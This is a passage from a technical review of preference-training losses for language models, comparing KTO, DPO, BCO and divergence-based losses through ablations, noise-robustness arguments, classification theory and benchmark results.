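KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, is striking because both methods used the same data and starting model. KTO also led DPO by a wide margin on this benchmark in Meng and colleagues' Mistral Base setting. On TydiQA, however, it scored five points below SFT.

Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. If so, KTO answered 27 more questions correctly than DPO, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain differences of four or five points between variants.

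KTO might have benefited from data in which every good answer was implicitly paired with a bad one for the same prompt. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairs by keeping only one answer per prompt. This halved the data, but the average score hardly changed. They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where the restriction cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The margins of error are about 3.6 points, so the restricted version matched DPO but did not clearly beat it.

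In another test they discarded up to 90% of the good answers before training Llama-7B, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset. This shows that KTO can work on lopsided data, but DPO was easy to beat here, because at this model size preference training had added almost nothing to SFT.

Human judges gave KTO its clearest win over DPO. Workers at an annotation company compared the two Mistral models' answers with the SFT targets on 214 OpenAssistant conversations, after skipping questions that needed expertise. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the target 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a significant difference of 10.8 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 5.2 points. But with so few conversations, the extra 5.6 points are only about one standard error if we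 treat the two evaluations as independent, so people may not favour KTO more strongly than GPT-4 does.

### Taking the loss apart

In the most informative ablation, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced $1-\sigma(\cdot)$ with $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$, which makes the value function concave everywhere, as in DPO. They kept the reference point, the weights and the single-answer format the same. GSM8K fell by 11.0 points and BBH by 9.4, and the average dropped to 36.4, close to DPO's 36.1. Nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment therefore depends on how the value function curves for losses.

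This result is the best evidence for the psychological explanation. People become less sensitive to additional losses as their losses grow, and a loss function with this property performs better than one that, like DPO's, lacks it. But the change that removes this property also restores DPO's heavy weighting of examples that the policy gets badly wrong, so the result fits an explanation based on mislabelled data equally well.

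The reference point matters less, although it is central to prospect theory. Fixing $z_0$ at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and 1.8 on average, but KTO still led DPO by two points. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting it to zero when SFT has already used the same good answers, because the estimate then quickly shrinks to zero. KTO's remaining lead may depend on how well the researchers tuned DPO. KTO with a zero reference point and equal weights is APO-Zero, which trailed DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' more thoroughly tuned comparison.

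The risk-neutral version of KTO replaces the curved value function with a straight line, which lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 6.1. The drop is weak evidence for the psychology behind KTO, because the straight line's defect is that it never levels off. Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline has the same defect, and any loss that levels off avoids it, including DPO's.

Removing the reference model had a milder effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed a uniform reference model, which saves memory because there is no second model to store. The average fell by 1.1 points, but the results became more sensitive to the two weights.

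They also trained a model with KTO on good answers alone, the same data SFT uses. Its average over the six benchmarks was 31.1 at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 29.6 at $\beta$ = 0.01, compared with 29.7 for SFT. A value function modeled on how people value gains and losses therefore adds little when the training data has no bad answers.

### Loss aversion in reverse

The median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the opposite for KTO. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers, they generally advise keeping

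$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

so that good answers count at least as much in total as bad ones. On unbalanced samples from three older datasets, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, whichever kind of answer was scarcer. On UltraFeedback, equal totals worked best. Their explanation is that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones, and they expect heavier weights on bad answers to help with tasks such as preventing toxic text.

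The Zephyr-SFT experiments varied the balance while keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1 and the numbers of good and bad answers equal.

| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (bad answers count double) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 (good answers count double) | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The first row comes closest to human loss aversion, and its BBH score is almost 16 points below SFT's. Doubling the weight on good answers also hurts performance. Equal weights are best on both benchmarks, although unequal weights do slightly better on the code benchmark HumanEval.

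The version of KTO that worked best has no loss aversion. It weights good and bad answers equally, and the logistic curve is equally steep at equal distances on either side of the reference point. Unequal weights are only a rough substitute for loss aversion, because they depend on an answer's label. A good answer that falls below the reference point keeps the weight $\lambda_D$, although prospect theory would count it as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest raising the weight in such cases but leave this to future work.

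The gains also appeared where human biases have little obvious role. An AI model labelled UltraFeedback, and GSM8K tests arithmetic, which has objectively right answers. This evidence is not decisive, because the labelling model might have picked up human biases from its training text.

### Theorems about values and contradictory labels

KTO can match or beat DPO on the same data, even though splitting the pairs discards information. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to explain this, in addition to the result about fading gradients.

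Two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-specific term are equivalent for DPO, but one theorem shows that they can give the same answers different human values. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and −1, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference point is 0. A logistic value function gives them values of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 2 to both rewards changes the values to 0.95 and 0.73, although the difference between the rewards stays the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that fitting preferences doesn't necessarily maximise human value, and suggest that this may help explain KTO's larger lead with human judges.

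The theorem depends largely on the assumption that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If the reference point is the average reward, as in KTO's own derivation, it also rises by 2, so the values do not change. The theorem also doesn't show that KTO recovers people's values any better than DPO does.

The other theorem deals with contradictory labels, in the case where a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and most judges prefer A. The best DPO policy may still write B more often, because when judges disagree the optimum starts from the reference model's odds. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update always raises the odds of A if the two weights are equal and the reference point stays fixed during the update.

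This compares the end of DPO training with the direction of a single KTO step. DPO's optimum also raises the odds of A above the reference model's, but only by a limited amount. In the two-answer case, the KTO loss keeps falling until the policy always writes A, whether the majority preferring A is 90% or 51%. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that wide use of such models could make people's preferences more alike.

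The guarantee that Ethayarajh and colleagues use to explain KTO's success also depends on giving good and bad labels equal weight. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer A to B and that bad labels count 2.25 times as much as good ones, as in human loss aversion. A's bad labels then have a total weight of 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 of its good labels, so training pushes A down. It pushes B down harder, but if the reference model writes B more than about three times as often as A, the first KTO step still lowers the odds of A, so the guarantee no longer holds.

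### Wrong labels without psychology

Ethayarajh has suggested in lecture slides that KTO's success may come from how it handles noisy and inconsistent feedback. This explanation needs no claim about human feelings, and Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, supply the mathematics for it. They treat a preference pair as a classification problem and consider losses $\ell$ with the property that $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ equals a constant $K$ at every margin $m$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

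$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K$$

If a loss's values at margins $m$ and $-m$ add up to a constant, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels only multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same policy is still best. The S-shaped loss $1-\sigma(m)$ has this property because its two values add up to 1, but DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, does not. With unlimited data and a policy that could represent anything, DPO would still rank the answers correctly, because most labels would still be right. But a real model has to compromise between examples, and DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that contradict what the model has already learned, which include many of the mislabelled ones.

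Nishimori and colleagues replaced DPO's loss with the S-shaped one and changed nothing else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and deliberately flipped some of the labels. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' answers with reference answers:

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | DPO | S-shaped loss |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 60.3 | 63.3 |
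| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Anthropic's HH, none | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| Anthropic's HH, 40% | 79.6 | 82.1 |

On UltraFeedback, the S-shaped loss did better than the logistic loss even with no flipped labels, perhaps because the original labels already contain errors, and its lead grew as more labels were flipped. The advantage was larger still in a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was more likely to win and human attitudes to gains and losses played no part. With 40% of labels flipped, a reward model trained with the S-shaped loss picked the larger digit 68.8% of the time, against 58.3% with the logistic loss.

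Nishimori and colleagues did not test KTO, but the same algebra applies to it when the weights are equal and the reference point is fixed. An answer contributes $1-\sigma(u)$ to the loss if it is labeled good and $\sigma(u)$ if it is labeled bad, and these again add up to 1. The concave version of KTO lacks this property, and its performance fell to DPO's level. KTO also loses the property when the weights are unequal, so resistance to noise is also consistent with the finding that equal weights worked best, which prospect theory does not predict.

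This explanation has limits. The proof assumes that errors occur at random, but real judges make more mistakes on answers that are nearly equal in quality. Nishimori and colleagues can also handle errors that favour one side of a pair, but that result relies on swapping the two answers, so it does not apply to single answers. An S-shaped loss preserves only the order of the rewards, so it cannot recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

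### Independent tests since 2025

When a program labels the answers, the labels carry no human bias. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) used ordinary KTO as a baseline on mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check. They compared it with IRPO, a version of DPO with an added imitation term, and gave both methods similar numbers of examples. Llama-3.1-8B started at 53.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After one round of training, it scored 58.2% with IRPO and 56.2% with KTO. After three rounds, each on fresh answers from the latest model, it scored 55.4% with IRPO and 60.6% with KTO. After one round with two 70-billion-parameter models, KTO was 1.2 points ahead of IRPO on one and level with it on the other.

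Checking the labels with a program removed human bias, but some noise remained. Lin and colleagues asked another AI model to look for mistakes in the starting model's correct solutions, and it found a wrong step in 27.3% of them. Labels based on final answers can therefore reward faulty reasoning.

KTO also did better than DPO in *Bathys* (2026), a report on AI agents that search the web. Its developers trained two Qwen models with SFT and then with either KTO or DPO, using the same pool of successful and failed searches. They gave good and bad searches equal weight. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, KTO raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 3.5 points and DPO lowered it by 4.0. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the changes were +1.5 and −1.5 points. The developers caution that the two methods used the data in different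 forms, so the results compare whole training recipes rather than losses alone.

Other tests show no advantage for KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on answers to GSM8K problems with the same code and settings for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5% over five runs and DPO 49.8%, a difference well within chance. At 7 billion, DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO tested at the smaller size was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. But Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on models of about 8 billion parameters. This may have lowered KTO's score at the larger size.

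Results were similar on data labelled by people. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared KTO, DPO and three other preference methods. They trained models in one domain and tested them in another, for example training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The choice of loss often mattered less than how they adapted the model to the new domain, especially whether they used a larger model's answers as synthetic preferred examples.

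KTO did poorly when its labels were wrong in a systematic way. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, tried to teach a model to write like a particular user. They labelled that user's texts as good and other people's texts as bad, although there was nothing wrong with the other texts. On all five tasks, KTO's output shared fewer words with the user's real text than the output of plain SFT or a method based on DPO. KTO did even worse when the other texts came from people who wrote like the target user. Training was penalising features that the users shared, and resistance to random errors does little to prevent that.

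### How people judge text

None of these experiments tested whether people judge text against a reference point or with loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues took their value function from choices about money, and their human evaluation recorded only which answers people preferred. Researchers could test for a reference point by asking people to rate the same answer after reading either better or worse ones. To show loss aversion, they would also need to find that a drop in quality lowers ratings more than an equal improvement raises them.

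## The explanation from classification and the separation of distributions

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, much as a spam filter learns from messages marked as spam or not. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as the same kind of classification and connects it to DPO without appealing to how people feel about gains and losses.

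### A classifier inside the policy

A binary classifier computes a number for each item, called the logit, and the logistic function turns that number into a probability that the item is good. Jung and colleagues use the implicit reward as the logit. A reward of 0 then means that the answer is equally likely to be good or bad. The standard loss for training such a classifier is binary cross-entropy. For one good answer and one bad one, with $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ as their implicit rewards, it is

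$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

Each term involves only one answer, so the two answers need not belong to the same prompt. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the rewards and does need a pair. Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is always higher than DPO's loss on the same two answers. The proof rests on a lemma about any two numbers $a$ and $b$:

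$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)}} < \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}} = \sigma(a+b)$$

The inequality holds because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ are positive, which makes the left-hand denominator larger. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality. Setting $a = \hat r_w$ and $b = -\hat r_l$ then gives

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) < -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

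What is true of every pair is also true of the average over a dataset, which completes the proof.

Suppose the good answer has a reward of 1 and the bad one −0.5. The margin is 1.5, so the DPO loss is 0.201. The classifier's loss is 0.313 for the good answer plus 0.474 for the bad one, or 0.787 in total.

A policy that classifies answers well must therefore have a low DPO loss, but a low DPO loss does not guarantee good classification. Jung and colleagues concede that minimising an upper bound is not the same as minimising the original loss. The theorem does not cover KTO, because KTO's loss is not an upper bound on DPO's. With equal weights, KTO's combined loss on a good and a bad answer never exceeds 2, while DPO's loss can grow without limit.

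### Where to put the threshold

A classifier can place its dividing line anywhere. If it subtracts a number $\delta$ from every reward, the difference between two rewards stays the same, so the bound still holds. The size of the gap depends on

$$e^{-(\hat r_w - \delta)} + e^{\,\hat r_l - \delta}$$

which is smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards. In the example, the best shift is 0.25. Both answers are then 0.75 from the threshold, on their correct sides, and the loss falls from 0.787 to 0.774.

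That reduction is tiny, but the shift matters much more when both rewards have drifted in the same direction. With rewards of −2 and −3.5, the margin and the DPO loss are the same as before, but the unshifted classifier has a loss of 2.157 because it classifies the good answer as bad. A shift of −2.75 brings the loss back to 0.774.

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses a single shift for the whole dataset. It places the threshold halfway between the average reward of good answers and the average reward of bad answers. A moving average keeps the estimate steady during training.

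BCO differs from DPO mainly in using one threshold for all prompts. If it instead used the midpoint of each pair's rewards, each answer would be $m/2$ from the threshold, where $m$ is the reward margin, and the pair's loss would be $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$. Halving $\beta$ halves the margin, so this is DPO's loss at half the usual $\beta$, multiplied by two. Gorbatovski and colleagues blame a similar limitation for the weaker results of single-answer losses in their comparison, since reward levels can differ between prompts.

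The shift also gives KTO's reference point a competing interpretation. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive that point from human judgement, as the average reward of what the model might have written. In a classifier, it is the boundary between good and bad outputs, and its best position depends on the data. KTO's reference point is never negative, whereas the classifier's midpoint usually should be.

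A small case shows why. Suppose that the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, and training raises A to 80%. With $\beta$ = 1, A's reward is log 1.6 = 0.47, B's is log 0.4 = −0.92, and the midpoint is −0.22. At 95%, the rewards are 0.64 and −2.30, and the midpoint falls to −0.83. A can at most double its probability, so its reward can never pass log 2 = 0.69. With a threshold of zero, the classifier could never be more than 67% sure that A is good, even if the policy wrote nothing else. (Full-length answers start with tiny probabilities and have far more room to rise.)

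More generally, the average implicit reward over the reference model's own answers equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is zero or negative. If SFT has already taught the reference model to write answers like those in the dataset, the average reward over the dataset must fall as the policy learns. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO hinders this decline by setting negative reference points to zero. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a public set of conversations, the reference point fell to zero early in training.

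The criticism is fair about training. If a good answer has a reward of −1 in a dataset whose midpoint is −2, KTO treats it as a loss, while BCO correctly places it above the midpoint. The criticism is less fair about the derivation, because KTO's reference point estimates a different quantity, the KL divergence averaged over the policy's answers, which cannot be negative.

### BCO against DPO and KTO

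In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues tested BCO on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran SFT on the chosen answers, then trained with each loss, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to unseen prompts with the chosen answers to those prompts.

On UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO and BCE, the classifier without a shift, improved on SFT but usually fell short of DPO. BCO roughly matched DPO, and its small leads on the two larger models were not statistically significant. BCO and DPO ended up about equally far from the reference model, while KTO and BCE stayed much closer to it.

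KTO may have stayed near the reference model partly because its learning rate was too low, which complicates the comparison. All the methods used $\beta$ = 0.1 and, on these two datasets, a learning rate of 0.0000005. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at ten times that rate.

BCO did best on HelpSteer2, where people had rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. For BCO and KTO, Jung and colleagues marked the answers with the top score as good and all the others as bad. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt and dropped ties. BCO beat DPO on all four models in GPT-4o's judgement, and KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones. A separate experiment started from finished chat models and used standard benchmarks:

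| Training on HelpSteer2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points or slightly more, so BCO's lead over DPO there is suggestive at best. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because BCO's labels identified which winning answers were poor and DPO's pairs did not. Only 38.65% of the answers had the top score, and no pair could contain two of them because ties were excluded. In about 23% of the pairs, therefore, BCO treated both answers as bad, while DPO trained the model to prefer the better of the two.

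KTO may also have had a handicap. Good answers were scarcer, so BCO training repeated them to restore the balance. For KTO, the paper reports a weight of 1.58 on the bad answers, which makes the imbalance worse. If the researchers used that weight, good answers carried only 0.4 times the total weight of bad ones, far below the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues advise. The reported weight could also be a mistake in the description.

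### The conflict with KTO's own ablation

Ethayarajh and colleagues had tested a version of KTO with a logarithmic loss and the same reference point. Because that reference point often shrinks to zero, this version is nearly the same as BCE. Its average benchmark score was lower than the original KTO's and almost as low as DPO's. Jung and colleagues, however, found that KTO and BCE performed about equally, and both worse than DPO.

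Different data cannot fully explain this, because both teams used UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues did rely mostly on tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, while Jung and colleagues measured how much a judge liked the answers. But the logarithmic version of KTO also lost ground on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge.

Length may account for some of the difference. On Capybara, the 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 417 tokens per answer after BCO, 387 after DPO, 324 after BCE and 323 after KTO. Jung and colleagues note that length rose roughly in line with performance. They instructed GPT-4o to ignore length when judging, though judge models do not always do so. BCO still beats KTO on the AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table, which are corrected for length.

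The starting point also differed. Three passes of SFT over the chosen answers would have left KTO less to learn from them and pushed its reference point towards zero. This, together with a single low learning rate, looks like the most plausible source of the conflict, but neither team varied these settings in a way that would confirm it.

BCO's advantage over BCE is easier to interpret because the two losses differ only in the threshold, so the threshold's position must matter for a logarithmic loss. Neither team tried a midpoint threshold with an S-shaped loss, so it is unknown whether KTO would also improve with one.

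### Measuring the distance between good and bad answers

A classifier can separate good answers from bad ones only if they differ, and statisticians have long known that the lowest loss it can reach measures how much they differ. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008) uses this fact to estimate the divergence between two distributions by minimising a classification-like loss. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to preference training in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They argue that the losses estimate a divergence between the distribution of preferred answers, $P$, and that of dispreferred ones, $Q$.

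KTO corresponds to total variation, BCO to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a new method called KLDO to the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the measure used in RLHF's penalty, here the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over the preferred answers. For a single prompt, with the sum running over all answers, the other two are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

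Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and 80% of judges prefer A. Then A is the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time.

| Divergence | Matching loss | Judges split 50 to 50 | 80 to 20 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | KTO | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | BCO | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| KL | KLDO | 0 | 0.83 | infinite |

The match between KTO and total variation takes only a few steps. Let $T$ be any function that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Total variation is the largest possible gap between the average score of chosen answers and that of rejected answers:

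$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_{0 \le T \le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q[T]\big)$$

The best $T$ gives 1 to every answer more common among the chosen answers and 0 to every answer more common among the rejected ones. In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Now use KTO's logistic value as the score, $T = \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the answer's scaled distance from the reference point. With equal weights, the average KTO loss on good answers plus the average on bad answers is

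$$\mathbb{E}_P[1-\sigma(u)] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\sigma(u)] = 1 - \big(\mathbb{E}_P[\sigma(u)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\sigma(u)]\big) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

In the example, the loss approaches its lower bound of 0.4 as the policy pushes A far above the reference point and B far below it. Lowering the KTO loss therefore means finding a score that separates chosen from rejected answers as well as possible. By the same reasoning, the minimum BCO loss is $2\log 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$, or about 1.00 here.

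Total variation depends only on which answers are more common among the chosen ones, so KTO's ideal policy favors even a narrow majority. Under the other two losses, the ideal policy also depends on how much more common they are. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by $(P/Q)^{1/\beta}$ and rescales the results. At $\beta$ = 1, an 80 to 20 split multiplies the odds of A by 16 under BCO and by 4 under DPO, which agrees with the finding that BCO acts like DPO with half the $\beta$.

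This account explains why imitation falls short. A stock phrase that opens half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones has a ratio of 1, so a loss that tracks the ratio neither encourages nor discourages it, while imitation teaches the phrase along with everything else. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* estimates that ratio directly and proves that its method converges to the preferred distribution without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

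DPO fits this explanation less neatly. Its loss compares two answers inside one logarithm, so it does not split into an average over good answers and an average over bad ones. Haldar and colleagues therefore have to define a special "DPO-induced" divergence for it. The explanation fits single-answer losses most naturally, but these did worse than pairwise losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' best-tuned comparison.

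### Separation inside the model

If training estimates a divergence, it should have a detectable effect on the network. Haldar and colleagues looked for one in how models represent safe and harmful prompts internally. They argue that a model trained on safety preferences has to learn, in effect, to classify prompts as safe or harmful, because that determines whether it should comply or refuse. Its hidden representations of the two groups should therefore move apart.

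They found this separation after training with every method they tested, though the degree varied. It was stronger with pairs that contrasted compliance with refusal than with ordinary preference data. Models with more separation were generally more robust to attempts to get around their safeguards.

The most detailed figures come from Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*. They measured separation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two groups overlap completely and grows as they move apart. They trained with the familiar methods and also with losses taken directly from the formulas for various divergences, with no reference point.

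| Loss | Divergence | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 2.48 |
| DPO | DPO-induced | 5.77 |
| KTO | Total variation | 5.99 |
| Plain loss | Total variation | 13.46 |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | 8.53 |
| Plain loss | Jensen-Shannon | 9.14 |
| Plain loss | KL | 8.29 |
| Plain loss | Reverse KL | 14.34 |
| Plain loss | Pearson χ² | 17.33 |

KTO and the plain total-variation loss estimate the same divergence with the same S-shaped curve, but the plain loss produced more than twice as much separation. Their formulas differ mainly in KTO's reference point. This fits the complaint that the reference point hinders separation, though other training settings might also have differed. It also means that the divergence alone is a poor predictor of separation. BCO and the plain Jensen-Shannon loss, by contrast, produced similar amounts of separation.

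Separation is an indirect measure, and it concerns prompts rather than the quality of answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following hardly varied among these methods. The safety results mostly favoured the plain losses over DPO and KTO, but the best divergence changed with model size. A loss might also separate the prompts more just because it moves the policy further from its starting point, and the experiment does not control for that.

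### Losses with the wrong curve

The plain losses matter to the dispute with prospect theory because some of them have value functions very different from human ones. For reverse KL, which swaps the roles of $P$ and $Q$, the loss is $e^{-\hat r}$ for a good answer and $\hat r$ for a bad one, up to a constant. This loss becomes rapidly more sensitive as a good answer's reward falls, whereas people become less sensitive as their losses grow. A good answer with a reward of −3 gets a weight of $e^3$, or about 20, in the gradient, while KTO gives the same answer a weight of 0.045 if its reference point is zero.

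The Pearson χ² loss for a bad answer is $\hat r + \hat r^2/4$. As the reward decreases, this loss falls until the reward reaches −2 and then rises. No human-aware loss (HALO) can reverse direction this way, so the Pearson χ² loss, which produced the most separation on this model, is not a HALO.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared the same divergences on a different task. They collected five answers to each prompt from models of varying ability and ranked them with a reward model. They kept only the prompts where the scores were clearly apart. After training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, they checked how well its own probabilities, corrected for length, reproduced the ranking. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

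| Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.09 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.15 |
| Reverse KL | 0.16 |

Of the two best losses, total variation almost ignores badly misjudged good answers, while reverse KL concentrates on them. It is hard to explain why both do well from the shape of the curve alone, whether the explanation appeals to human feelings or to mislabelled data. Total variation, which has KTO's curve, also beat Jensen-Shannon, which has BCO's, on rankings from which the researchers had removed the doubtful cases, so the S-shaped curve may have advantages besides resistance to noise. However, all the correlations are low and the model is tiny.

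Both losses beat a version of DPO for rankings on all four larger models tested, when GPT-4.1 mini compared each trained model's answers with those of its untrained version. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won 81% of these comparisons when trained with total variation, 70% with reverse KL and 57% with the ranked DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 55%, 51% and 49%.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* extends the account to reinforcement learning, where a program scores each new answer and nobody supplies preferences. Haldar and colleagues treat answers with above-average rewards as the good distribution and the rest as the bad one. On mathematics problems, their losses generally matched or slightly beat GRPO, a standard method that also favors answers scoring above their group's average. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the χ² version scored 61.7% on MATH-500, compared with 60.6%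 for GRPO.

The classification view has also led to a fix for a known failure of KTO. When Ma and colleagues taught models to write like a particular user, BCO did slightly better than KTO, but its output still shared fewer words with the user's real text than SFT's did. The "bad" training texts were written by other people, and some of them would have suited the user well. The standard remedy in classification, which nothing in prospect theory would have suggested, is positive-unlabelled learning. It estimates the share of good examples among the supposed bad ones and subtracts their expected effect from the loss. With this correction, the method beat KTO, BCO, SFT and a DPO-based rival on word overlap in all five tasks.

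### Where the two explanations disagree

Under both explanations, a machine can label the data and KTO should work. They differ on where the threshold should be. If KTO works because it judges answers as people do, its reference point should track what the model usually writes. A classifier does best with a threshold between the rewards of the good and bad answers in the data, even when that threshold is negative. BCO does better than BCE, which supports using the midpoint rather than zero as the threshold, but only for a logarithmic loss.

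The two accounts also differ in what they imply about changes in the data. On the divergence account, pairs that contrast more sharply should help under any loss, and no loss can learn much from chosen and rejected answers with the same distribution. The stronger separation from compliance and refusal pairs fits this prediction. It does not refute the theory of Ethayarajh and colleagues, which attributes part of the success to the loss itself, independently of the data, and makes no prediction about changes in the data.

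If the human-bias account is right, a curve that flattens for large losses should do better than one that steepens, at least when labels are reliable enough that noise cannot explain the difference. The success of total variation supports this prediction, but the success of reverse KL is evidence against it.

A direct test would pair each curve, S-shaped and logarithmic, with KTO's reference point and with the midpoint. It would tune the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each of the four combinations, then train each one on clean labels and again with some labels deliberately flipped. Researchers have tested three of the four in separate studies with different settings, but nobody seems to have run them all side by side.

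## Whether trained models rank preferred answers higher

The explanations so far describe how training moves two answers apart. Chen and colleagues tested released models and found little support for a further assumption in many accounts of DPO, that a trained model is more likely to write the preferred answer than the dispreferred one.

### Released models and the ideal

They measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets, including UltraFeedback, AlpacaFarm, SHP and Anthropic's HH. Ten models without preference training, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, rarely did well except on one synthetic dataset. Four 7-billion-parameter models with preference training also stayed below 60% on most of the datasets. (The UltraFeedback scores look worse than they are. That dataset has four answers per prompt, and a model got credit only for putting all four in the right order,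 which guessing achieves about 4% of the time.)

A low score could mean that the training objective does not require a higher one. To check, Chen and colleagues used the formula for DPO's best policy to compute the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce on AlpacaFarm. The table shows the median over a range of $\beta$ values. In the right half, each answer's log-probability is divided by its length.

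| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Gap | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 57 | 54 | 98 | 44 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 57 | 53 | 97 | 44 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 53 | 54 | 73 | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 59 | 53 | 97 | 44 |

Without the length correction, all four models rank the preferred answer higher in fewer than half of pairs, probably because preferred answers tend to be longer. With the correction, they do so in slightly more than half. The corrected figure is hard to interpret, though, because models generate text from the uncorrected probabilities.

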